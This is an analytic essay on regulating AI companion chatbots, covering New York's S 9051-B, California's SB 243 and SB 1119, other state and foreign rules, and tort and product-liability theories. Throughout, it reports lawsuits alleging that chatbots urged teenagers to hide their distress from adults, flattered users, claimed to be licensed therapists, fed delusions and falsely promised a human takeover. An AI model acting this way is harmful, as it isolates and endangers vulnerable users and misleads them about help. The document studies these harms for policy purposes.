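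Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites a study in which 3% of participants reported, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. Such reports can't show what would have happened otherwise, but they suggest that warmth is not purely a hazard. In Adam Raine's case, ChatGPT kept him talking for months and, by his parents' account, advised him not to open up to his mother. His case suggests that warmth is easier to defend when the chatbot uses it to bring in another person. Warmth also doesn't make up for a dangerous answer. Axios' *Study* (2026) found that newer chatbots were more likely to add safety language to harmful replies, and noted that adding a hotline or an expression of concern does not solve the problem.

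### Comfort, choice and courtesy

Restrictions on interaction might take away the kind of comfort Clare Huntington got from an AI companion. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she describes creating a companion called Edith and texting it about a bad day at work for about 35 minutes on the subway. She felt better when she got off. She also had a husband to tell when she got home, and a user who has nobody would lose more if they lost their companion.

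Such losses occurred recently in China, after new national rules on human-like AI led several companies to restrict or retire companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines posts about these changes on the social network RedNote. Some users saved their chat records and tried to rebuild a companion elsewhere, but the records did not always bring back the shared memories or the familiar manner. The study can't show how common such grief was, because people who post about a loss are not a representative sample of all users.

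Fraser and colleagues accept that abrupt changes hurt people, and they want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice. This answers the objection for people already attached to a companion, but it does less for lonely people who have not yet tried one and might have benefited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on companions' psychological and social effects mixed, so the size of that lost benefit is not yet known.

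Another objection is that restricting interaction is paternalistic towards adults. A man who wants a flattering companion may harm nobody else, and the law lets adults choose bad partners. Huntington largely accepts this, so her stricter proposals apply to minors. Her example is a companion called "Possessive Boyfriend", whose behaviour matches a domestic violence hotline's list of warning signs. An adult might knowingly choose it, but she questions whether a company should sell it to a 13-year-old.

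But consent covers only what a person agreed to. Another interviewee in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said her companion accused her of being unfaithful and made her explain herself over and over. A rule against such pressure would protect her choices. Respect for autonomy therefore supports distinguishing affection an adult requests from pressure a company's product adds.

ITIF cites a study in *Science* as a reason to leave flattery alone, because users in the study preferred sycophantic models even when those models gave bad advice. This preference is weak evidence of an informed choice, since people who enjoy agreement may not notice when it misleads them.

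Information restrictions can be just as paternalistic. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chatbots should owe users a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the user's interests first. It discusses a user who wants tips on the best vape, and answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. On that view, the chatbot could mention the health risks and still answer. This argument applies better to adults in a stable state of mind than to people in acute crisis, whose wishes may change by morning. For people in crisis, a temporary restriction on either interaction or information is easier to justify than a permanent one.

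Rules on interaction may also restrict ordinary courtesy. ITIF observes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. Some proposals are broad enough to justify this concern. The Young People's Alliance wants to reserve human-like chatbots for adults, and Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reports that the group's definition of human-like includes behaviour that could lead someone to believe an AI has emotions or desires. That definition might cover a chatbot saying "I'm glad that helped".

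Yet ITIF also recommends parental controls that could restrict sycophantic language, and a company offering such a control must decide what counts as sycophancy. Its definition can be less exact than one used to comply with a statute, because misreading the statute may bring a penalty, whereas a badly tuned setting annoys a parent.

Hinduja avoids the problem of tone by naming specific acts. He would prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human when someone asks directly, discouraging a user from leaving, or encouraging a user to keep secrets from trusted adults. A chatbot can be polite without breaking any of these rules. But such a short list would not cover a chatbot that steadily agrees with a user's delusion.

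Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and a colleague suggest a different solution in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (Issues in Science and Technology). A minor would choose the chatbot's role, such as tutor or companion, at the start of each conversation and couldn't change it afterward. A tutor could be friendly but would still have to correct mistakes. However, teenagers may confide in a chatbot during any conversation, so a locked tutor would need a way to respond when a girl doing biology homework mentions that she has stopped eating.

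### Bans, time limits and long conversations

Some critics want every kind of restriction at once. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls for a ban on AI companions for under-18s, real age verification, limits on the general-purpose chatbots that minors can use, and a block on romantic or sexual content.

ITIF opposes most of that list. It argues that bans would cut young people off from support available at any hour and would make companies check every user's age, while children often find ways around them. It calls government time limits a blunt mandate that undermines parents, and such limits do count time spent studying algebra the same as time spent talking about despair.

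Fraser and colleagues think the usual objections to age gates are less serious for chatbots than for social media, because minors could still use chatbots with adequate safeguards. This argument would fail under a law that defined AI companions so broadly that it barred minors from every assistant.

Instead of bans and caps, ITIF favours parental controls, a device signal that identifies child users to apps, and referral to crisis services. Parental controls suit families with different views of what a child can handle. But Huntington points out that many parents lack the technical knowledge to use them and can't determine which mental health apps are safe and effective. In objecting to the storage of children's chat logs, ITIF itself acknowledges that some parents do not have their children's best interests in mind. Parental controls also don't help adults in crisis.

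Hinduja would regulate how a system behaves late in a conversation, regardless of its app store label. He bases his argument on the case of Adam Raine, in which the same product went from homework assistant to confidant. He wants the law to name prohibited acts and require safety tests that continue past the opening exchanges, so that developers learn how a model behaves as a session lengthens. These tests would support restrictions on both interaction and information, because they could reveal whether a chatbot starts to discourage users from leaving or gives out details late in a session that it refused at the start.

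He would still use product categories, reserving the strongest measures for products built to sustain a relationship, which he would identify by how the company designed and sold them. He wants these products to have protective settings on by default, easy controls for turning memory off, and a documented way to route a user in crisis to live help. But a teenager can come to depend just as heavily on a general assistant that may not meet his definition of a companion. Only the general rules on behaviour would then protect her, so those rules would need to be strong enough without the extra measures.

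### Encouragement to act on a fact

Suppose the 15-year-old already knows, from a textbook, how long people have survived without food. She tells the chatbot that she means to keep fasting, and it replies that she is strong enough to do it. The reply is dangerous because it encourages her to use a fact she already has. It contains no fact for an information restriction to remove, and a narrow interaction restriction might also miss it because it doesn't claim friendship or affection.

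Research on harmful conversations sometimes treats information and interaction together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a single category for methods, instructions and encouragement that would enable a user to self-harm, and excludes advice that aims to reduce risk without enabling harm. A safeguard built on that category would restrict replies based on what they help a particular person do. It would stop the chatbot from praising the girl's resolve but still let it explain why fasting is dangerous at her age and urge her to tell an adult.

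Tailored answers raise another problem. If the girl asks whether someone of her weight could safely go on until Friday, the danger comes from combining a general fact with what she has disclosed about herself. An information restriction could make the chatbot refuse to give a safe limit, while an interaction restriction on memory could keep it from using what she said last week.

The two restrictions can also conflict. The girl might ask on Thursday, in a new conversation and in neutral words, how long a person can fast. The chatbot can recognise the question as dangerous and withhold the figure if it has access to Monday's conversation, in which she said she had stopped eating. If a rule blocks that access, it may treat her as a student revising for a biology exam. A limit on memory would therefore need an exception for signs of danger, and the company would have to keep a record of the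 girl's most private disclosures to apply it.

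## What enacted and proposed laws restrict

New York has enacted the kind of limit on chatbot memory that would prevent a chatbot from recalling Monday's conversation on Thursday. It is one clause of S 9051-B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which applies from 1 January 2027. The statute makes no exception for signs of danger. Other clauses bar a chatbot from flattering a minor, offering an opinion or claiming to have feelings.

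Chatbot laws also impose duties about access and crisis response, and most statutes mix these with restrictions on information and interaction.

### New York's twelve features, clause by clause

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text that Hochul signed, defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features" in clauses (a) to (l). The first eight restrict interaction.

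Clauses (a) and (b) concern what a chatbot claims to be. Clause (a) covers outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. Clause (b) covers outputs that state or imply a personal relationship, a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure. Sewell Setzer's Daenerys character and the character that claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist would each probably have breached both clauses. An on-screen notice that characters are not real might not help the company, because the definition applies to what the chatbot does at any point in the interaction.

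The next three clauses restrict how the chatbot talks. Clause (c) covers personal opinions and emotional appeals, even when the minor asks for them, so a chatbot could tell a pupil which poem critics admire but could not name a favorite. Clause (d) covers flattery and sycophancy without defining either. Clause (e) covers unsolicited questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to a prompt. The chatbot may respond if the 15-year-old writes that she has been crying, but if she asks for help with algebra, it may not begin by asking how she feels.

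Clause (f) bars the use of health information or personal matters that the chatbot acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". The twelve-hour limit therefore matters only in sessions longer than twelve hours. A girl who closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later may have started a new session, though the statute doesn't define "session". The clause restricts use but not storage, so a company could keep her disclosures as long as the chatbot didn't draw on them. It also covers only information the user supplied, so a parent could apparently still enter a child's medical condition through a settings page.

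Clause (g) covers outputs that tend to deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature. This includes "credulous and unthinking minors", so a disclaimer that most 17-year-olds understand may not be enough. Clause (h) lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

Clauses (i) and (l) restrict information. Clause (i) covers outputs that endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse. It doesn't ban all discussion of these subjects, but "facilitate" could cover a neutral fact if the chatbot gives it to someone who plans to use it. Clause (l) covers outputs that are, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

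Clause (j) covers encouraging users to keep the conversations secret, isolate themselves, or avoid seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults. ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine not to open up to his mother would clearly fall under this clause. Clause (k) covers outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. An operator with weak guardrails has less to override, so this clause may restrict companies with strong guardrails the most.

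None of the twelve clauses requires a crisis protocol. New York's older companion law requires one, and S 9051-B leaves that law in force. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported on the governor's open letter telling companies that the older law had taken effect. Clause (f) might restrict a system that looks for a worsening pattern over several weeks, because such a system has to use what the user disclosed in earlier sessions. A company might argue that the clause restricts only what the chatbot draws on in conversation, not what a separate monitor reads, but the text does not settle the point.

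### How the bill changed before Hochul signed it

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a different bill in January, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Legislators removed provisions that would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured users sue for punitive damages. They also removed a provision requiring courts to presume that a chatbot contributed to a user's injury if it had encouraged the act that caused the injury.

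Legislators made the rule on flattery stricter. The January bill covered outputs that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety, while the signed law covers flattery of any kind. A chatbot that overpraises a harmless short story may therefore breach the law, though it would have complied with the bill. Legislators also removed a reference to substantial physical harm to others, so clause (i) does not mention violence against another person. If a minor had an exchange like Stein-Erik Soelberg's, the law could cover it only under the clauses on sycophancy or isolation.

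The "advanced chatbot" of the January bill became a "covered AI companion", which sounds narrower. The core of the definition stayed the same.

Further changes are possible. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) notes that the governor can use chapter amendments, follow-up bills that revise a law after she signs it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found an approval memo listed on the Senate's page. It also found one news report that gave a start date of 1 June 2027, which it could not reconcile with the bill. The signed text and ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) both give 1 January.

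### Which chatbots, which users and what penalty

The law treats any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation as an AI companion, whatever its maker calls it, so it covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as Replika. The duty applies to the operator that provides the chatbot to users, so a shop that licenses another company's model for its own chat window may have to comply.

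The law exempts a chatbot whose only job is one of these:

- answering customers' questions about a company's goods, services or accounts
- helping people with research, technical problems or working faster
- serving a company's own staff or internal operations

A chatbot that isn't kept for a company's internal use qualifies for an exemption only if it can't discuss anything outside its purpose. A coding tool that can discuss only code might qualify, but a general-purpose assistant could not. The law has no exemption for education.

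An operator may provide the listed features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used an approved method to establish that. A covered minor is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but an operator that never checks ages fails the second condition and must withhold the features from everyone. Teenagers can therefore still use the chatbot without the listed features, and adults who refuse an age check get the same version.

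Until the attorney general's rules take effect, operators must use a reasonable method of checking age that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. They may accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

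Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and she can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If each output counted, 40 flattering replies could cost an operator $1 million, while counting by feature or user would produce a very different sum. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) relays a question from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, about whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. The words "at any point" suggest it could.

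### The objections and the sponsors' reasons

Two business groups opposed the bill while legislators were still amending it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) called the bill's definitions vague and broad enough to cover tutors, language apps and research tools. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, New York State's main business lobby, criticized the ban on first-person pronouns and the provision allowing private lawsuits. Legislators later dropped both.

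The remaining objections vary in strength. The Business Council warned that the clause on emotional questions would stop a chatbot from asking "How can I help you today?", but that question is not about emotions. Its objection was stronger for a wellness app that asks "How are you feeling?" It was also stronger for a tutor that tells a pupil it thinks she did a great job, because the signed text still covers personal opinions. CCIA pointed out that a ban on encouraging self-isolation could apply to basic public health advice. The literal wording does allow that reading, but an attorney general has little reason to sue over advice to stay at home with flu.

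CCIA also wanted the law to protect only children under 13, because a 16-year-old doing research needs access to more material than a 7-year-old. This is a fair argument against restricting information for teenagers, but a weak one against restricting interaction, because a 16-year-old can do research without a chatbot that claims to love him. A limit of 13 would also have excluded Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

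The memory clause draws the most serious objection. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa repeats, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what she said the day before to warn her. An exception for health and safety would allow the warning and still largely serve the clause's purpose of preventing a feeling of continuing intimacy. CCIA's claim that the bill would end personalised tutoring is less certain, because a pupil's trouble with fractions may not count as a matter "personal to the user".

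Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet from the children's advocacy group that helped write the bill, defends the wide definition. It argues that teenagers who use a chatbot for school and later turn to personal topics are more likely to take its replies as advice from a trusted friend. Adam Raine's case supports that argument, since he used ChatGPT for geometry before he began confiding in it. A definition limited to products sold as companions would have missed his case, though a wide definition also covers tools that nobody has accused of harm.

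The sponsors spoke mainly about deaths. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously and that its sponsor, Alex Bores, presented it as a way to prevent deaths like Adam's. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Hochul read a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son died after prolonged use of a chatbot. Hochul promised that the law would protect children from being coached in self-harm and from chatbots posing as friends or girlfriends. She also said chatbots could no longer keep sensitive health information about minors, but clause (f) restricts only its use.

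The coaching that Hochul described falls mainly under clause (i). Opponents said little about that clause and concentrated on those about opinion, emotion and memory. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the wording leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the vagueness also raises First Amendment concerns, which a court may have to resolve.

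### California's companion laws

California approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls it the first enacted companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors. It applies only to chatbots that meet its definition of a companion, a narrower scope than that of New York's S 9051-B.

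The law's central duty concerns suicide. According to CalMatters (2026), an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The duty restricts information as well as governing crisis response, and it protects adults too.

For minors, SB 243 adds a reminder after every three hours of continuous use to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. Operators must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against encouraging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. These duties don't prevent a companion chatbot from calling itself a child's best friend, as long as it also reminds the child that it is an AI. According to the law firm ZwillGen, an injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

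Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It amends part of SB 243 and adds a chapter on children's safety, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes an annual assessment of risks to children and an independent audit of the operator's compliance. Gluck told LaCasse that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires testing and stronger parental controls. Newsom's package of children's bills also limits chatbot sessions, according to LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

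Suppose a chatbot tells a 12-year-old that it has missed her. In New York, the main question would be whether the chatbot sent that message. SB 1119 generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so a Californian regulator would look at how the company had tested and corrected the chatbot. That standard is fairer to an operator whose model produces a harmful output once despite careful work, but outsiders can check less because the audit reports stay confidential.

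### Other states and tests of capability

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed before SB 1119 and S 9051-B. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to maintain a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers users to help. All except New York's older law and Rhode Island's also give minors extra protection, generally by requiring reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. Interaction restrictions were already common, but most required companies to make an effort to prevent these outcomes, whereas S 9051-B prohibits the outcomes themselves.

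The crisis duties differ in what they require after the first referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law also requires companies to use clinical best practice in deciding how the chatbot should respond to someone who still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. ChatGPT's many referrals of Adam Raine would satisfy a rule that requires only a referral, but compliance with a rule like Oregon's would also depend on what the company did after those referrals.

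From 2027, Connecticut will bar companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut's list of these interactions is longer than other states' lists and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. The law's definition of a companion chatbot covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

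A capability test lets the state act before a harmful conversation takes place. But a language model can produce almost any sentence if a user pushes it hard enough, so the law's reach depends mostly on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable". Under a broad reading, no general-purpose assistant could serve minors without legal risk, and the law would in effect restrict minors' access to these assistants. A narrow reading would mainly require developers to test thoroughly before release, including in long conversations, where safeguards tend to weaken.

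Australia also regulates what chatbots can generate, but its rules mainly address subject matter. In September 2025 the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that took effect in March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes require services to keep children from restricted material their chatbots can generate, including sexual content and material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and rely on age checks to do so. A companion chatbot that never produces such material could still tell a child that she needs no other friends.

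### The federal bill and China's rules on dependence

The GUARD Act would protect minors mainly by restricting access, requiring age checks for every user and banning AI companions for minors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and Congress has not passed it. As introduced, the bill would also require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human, and would fine companies up to $100,000 if their chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

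The GUARD Act as introduced defines a companion as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Every current assistant meets the first condition, so the ban's reach depends on the second. "Facilitate" could cover any assistant that will discuss a user's bad day, and Hinduja's concern that an ordinary assistant could become a regulated companion is hardest to answer here. Wrongly treating ordinary assistants as companions would leave teenagers with no chatbot under the GUARD Act, whereas New York's law would only make the chatbot more formal.

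China's regulators have gone furthest in treating emotional dependence as a harm in itself. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services, ahead of the national rules that led companies to retire some AI companions. The draft barred providers from designing services to addict users, control them psychologically or replace human contact. It also required providers to assess how dependent users were becoming, intervene when someone showed extreme emotion or addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

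The draft also required companies to do more than provide a helpline number. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship. These duties address the failures alleged in the Raine and Shamblin cases more directly than most American laws do. They also require companies to monitor intimate conversations closely, and companies collecting those records in China operate under extensive state censorship and surveillance.

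### The laws side by side

| Law and status | Information | Interaction | Access | Crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S 9051-B (from 1 January 2027) | Promoting or facilitating self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; sexually explicit material | Claims of humanity or relationship, opinions, flattery, emotional questions, reuse of disclosures, secrecy | Age check before an operator may offer the listed features | None; the older law still applies |
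| California SB 243 (in force) | Suicide and self-harm content; sexual content for minors | AI disclosure; break reminders for minors | None | Protocol required before a chatbot may engage users |
| California SB 1119 (signed September 2026) | Covered through risk assessment and audit | Reasonable measures against emotional manipulation | Parental controls | Builds on SB 243 |
| Connecticut (from 2027) | Chatbots foreseeably capable of listed harms to minors | Same capability test | No offering to minors if the chatbot fails the test | Detection and referral |
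| GUARD Act (proposed) | Soliciting sexual conduct from minors; encouraging suicide | Repeated AI disclosure | Ban on companions for minors; age verification for all | None |
| Australian codes (in force) | Sexual, suicide, self-harm and disordered eating material | Not the main concern | Age checks for restricted material | Not the main concern |
| China (December 2025 draft) | Encouraging or glorifying suicide or self-harm | No design for addiction or control; dependence checks; two-hour reminders | Guardian's consent for minors' emotional companionship | Human takeover; contact with a guardian or emergency contact |

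American legislators have written their strictest interaction rules for minors. Under New York's S 9051-B, an adult such as Zane Shamblin could have passed an age check and used the features withheld from children. He might have been better protected if he had refused the check, because the operator would then have had to treat him as a child. Crisis protocols apply to users of any age, but one that requires only a helpline number would have added little in his case.

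## Acts and omissions in tort law

Zane Shamblin died in mid-2025, before California's companion chatbot law took effect. His parents are therefore suing mainly under tort law, which lets an injured person claim damages from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Judges have made most American tort law case by case, and it differs from state to state. Courts have long been more willing to hold people liable for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. The families of chatbot users accuse the companies of both.

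### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached this duty by being careless, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is of a kind for which courts award damages. A judge decides whether a duty existed, often before any evidence comes in, so a company that wins on that question early does not have to defend its safety testing to a jury.

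People almost always owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they rarely have a duty to rescue a stranger from a risk they did not create. A strong swimmer has no duty to save a drowning stranger unless she carelessly knocked him off the pier. Lawyers distinguish misfeasance, which is causing harm, from nonfeasance, which is failing to prevent harm one did not create.

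The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sums up these rules in its *Restatements* of tort law, which courts often follow. It recognises three main exceptions to the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger:

- A *special relationship*, such as a school's with its pupils, creates a duty to protect. Some relationships with a dangerous person create a duty to protect that person's potential victims.
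- A *voluntary undertaking* creates a duty when someone starts providing a service that should reduce a risk. They must take care if carelessness would make the danger worse than before, or if the other person relies on them.
- *Having created the danger*, even innocently, obliges a person to take care to limit the harm that follows.

*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) shows how the California Supreme Court has distinguished acts from omissions. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station popular with teenagers sent a disc jockey driving around the city and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers chased him in separate cars, and one of them forced another driver, Ronald Weirum, onto the centre divider, where his car overturned and he died. The station's owner argued that it had no special relationship obliging it to control the teenagers. The court held that Weirum's family did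 not need to show a special relationship, because the station had created the risk by broadcasting the contest.

California judges later read that ruling narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the family of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne records lost their case, partly because a recording does not urge a particular listener on in real time. A chatbot responds to one person in real time, so its maker would find it harder to rely on that distinction.

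*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) concerned a danger that the defendants had not created. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors asked the campus police to detain him. The police released him after he promised to avoid her, and he later killed her. The court held that once a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that permit it.

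### Which chatbot events are acts

Answering a dangerous question is the easiest chatbot behavior to classify as an act, because the company trained the model, runs it and delivers the answer to the user. Defamation law supports this classification, since a plaintiff must show that the defendant published the false statement. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with claims that Google's Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him (Claims Journal, 2026). Whether an act is careless depends partly on what the user has already told the chatbot.

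Refusing a question usually leaves the user no worse off than if she had never asked, so it looks like nonfeasance. A company lawyer could therefore argue that the model should refuse whenever it is in doubt, because the company may be liable for any reply, which is an act, but not for a refusal, which is an omission.

That policy works only if judges consider each message separately, which the American Law Institute advises against. Its test is whether the defendant's conduct as a whole created the risk. A driver who fails to brake has omitted an action, but no judge treats him as a bystander, because he was driving. Taken alone, ChatGPT's failure to end its conversations with Adam Raine is an omission, but it is closer to a failure to brake if the previous four months of conversation had increased the danger to him. The wording of a refusal can also do harm, for example if a boy has just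 disclosed a suicide attempt and is told that he has violated a usage policy.

Cultivating a user's reliance is also an act, although it takes months. A company chooses to give a companion chatbot a persona and a memory, and to have it prompt the user to return. A plaintiff can cite those choices as careless conduct, and can cite her resulting reliance as the reason the company owed her more protection than it would owe a stranger.

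Failing to alert anyone is the clearest example of an omission, so a plaintiff who sues over it usually needs one of the three exceptions. Judges have been cautious about applying them when the person who confided is also the person in danger. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not warned parents that their daughter was suicidal. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. Like a chatbot company, the pastors offered comfort without a clinical licence.

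Maryland's highest court reached a different result for schools in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). School counsellors had heard that a 13-year-old was talking about suicide, questioned her, and did not tell her father. The court held that the counsellors had a duty to use reasonable means to prevent her death. Parents suing a chatbot company over their child's death could cite *Eisel*, though the company would prefer that the court follow *Nally*.

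A lawsuit filed against Google in November 2026 alleges facts close to those of *Eisel*. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a 13-year-old who used Gemini on a school-issued Chromebook. Her lawyers allege that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, and that nobody at her school or home received an alert. They also sue under California's companion chatbot law, which would impose a statutory duty on Google if it covers Gemini.

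Plaintiffs often plead acts and omissions together. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the suit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting. She alleges that OpenAI failed to build a chatbot that would stay out of conversations about planning a crime, and that it failed to build one that would alert a human to an imminent threat. If she proves the first allegation, a judge may see the failure to alert anyone as part of the same dangerous conduct.

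### When a refusal could breach a duty

Suppose the 15-year-old has told a companion chatbot about her eating every night for three months, and each time it has told her she can always come back. One night she writes that she wants to die, and the service displays a policy notice and closes the conversation. Her lawyer could argue that the company had undertaken to support her. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a person who takes charge of someone helpless and in danger may stop helping, but must not leave them worse off than they were before the help began, and must take care over any imminent danger before leaving.

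The argument has weaknesses. The rule most naturally covers someone who has taken physical charge of another person, such as a driver who picks up an injured man. The company would argue that it had undertaken to provide conversation, not care, and might cite terms of use that say so. The girl's lawyer would also need evidence that relying on the chatbot had left the girl worse off, perhaps because she would otherwise have told an aunt. ChatGPT's alleged advice to Adam Raine not to open up to his mother is such evidence.

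Shamblin's parents have a more straightforward undertaking claim, based on ChatGPT's alleged false promise that a human would take over. Promising human help is an undertaking to reduce a risk, and someone who believes the promise has less reason to look for help elsewhere. A company that never offered a handover would not face this claim, so the undertaking rule can deter companies from announcing crisis features they cannot reliably deliver.

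A duty to take care when leaving would not oblige a chatbot to keep talking indefinitely. According to McGuireWoods, Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users when it should have refused or disengaged. Another plaintiff sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her. She accuses the company of designing the model never to say no, in the part of her complaint that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

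That order protected the woman. But the man had recently left a mental health facility, and losing a chatbot he relied on could have endangered him too. A company could address both risks by refusing the dangerous request early and keeping the conversation open long enough to connect the user with a person.

### Why plaintiffs also use product liability

Someone injured by a defective product can recover damages from the seller without proving carelessness. The seller's act is selling the product, so a missing safeguard is a flaw in what it sold, like a missing guard on a saw. Shamblin's parents argue that ChatGPT's design was defective under two common tests. Under the first, they say it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, they say its risks outweighed its benefits, because OpenAI could have built in firm refusals and a working route to human help. Under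 either test, they can object that ChatGPT alerted nobody without having to prove a special relationship.

In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero applies the same reasoning to intimacy. She argues that a court could find an AI companion defective if its maker designed it to maximise engagement and encourage dependence. She also argues that companies should at least warn users of the danger.

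To win a product liability claim, the plaintiff must show that a chatbot is a product and not a service. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. The plaintiff must also show that the defect lies in the chatbot's design and not in the ideas it conveys. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate what they had picked. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that product liability does not extend to the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

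The alleged defect in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was in an app's design rather than in any ideas it conveyed. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. Three young men died when their car hit a tree at over 100 mph, and the parents of two of them alleged that users believed the app would reward them for reaching that speed. Snap relied on Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. The Ninth Circuit held that the statute did not bar the claim, because the parents were challenging the filter's design and not anything a user had published. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective.

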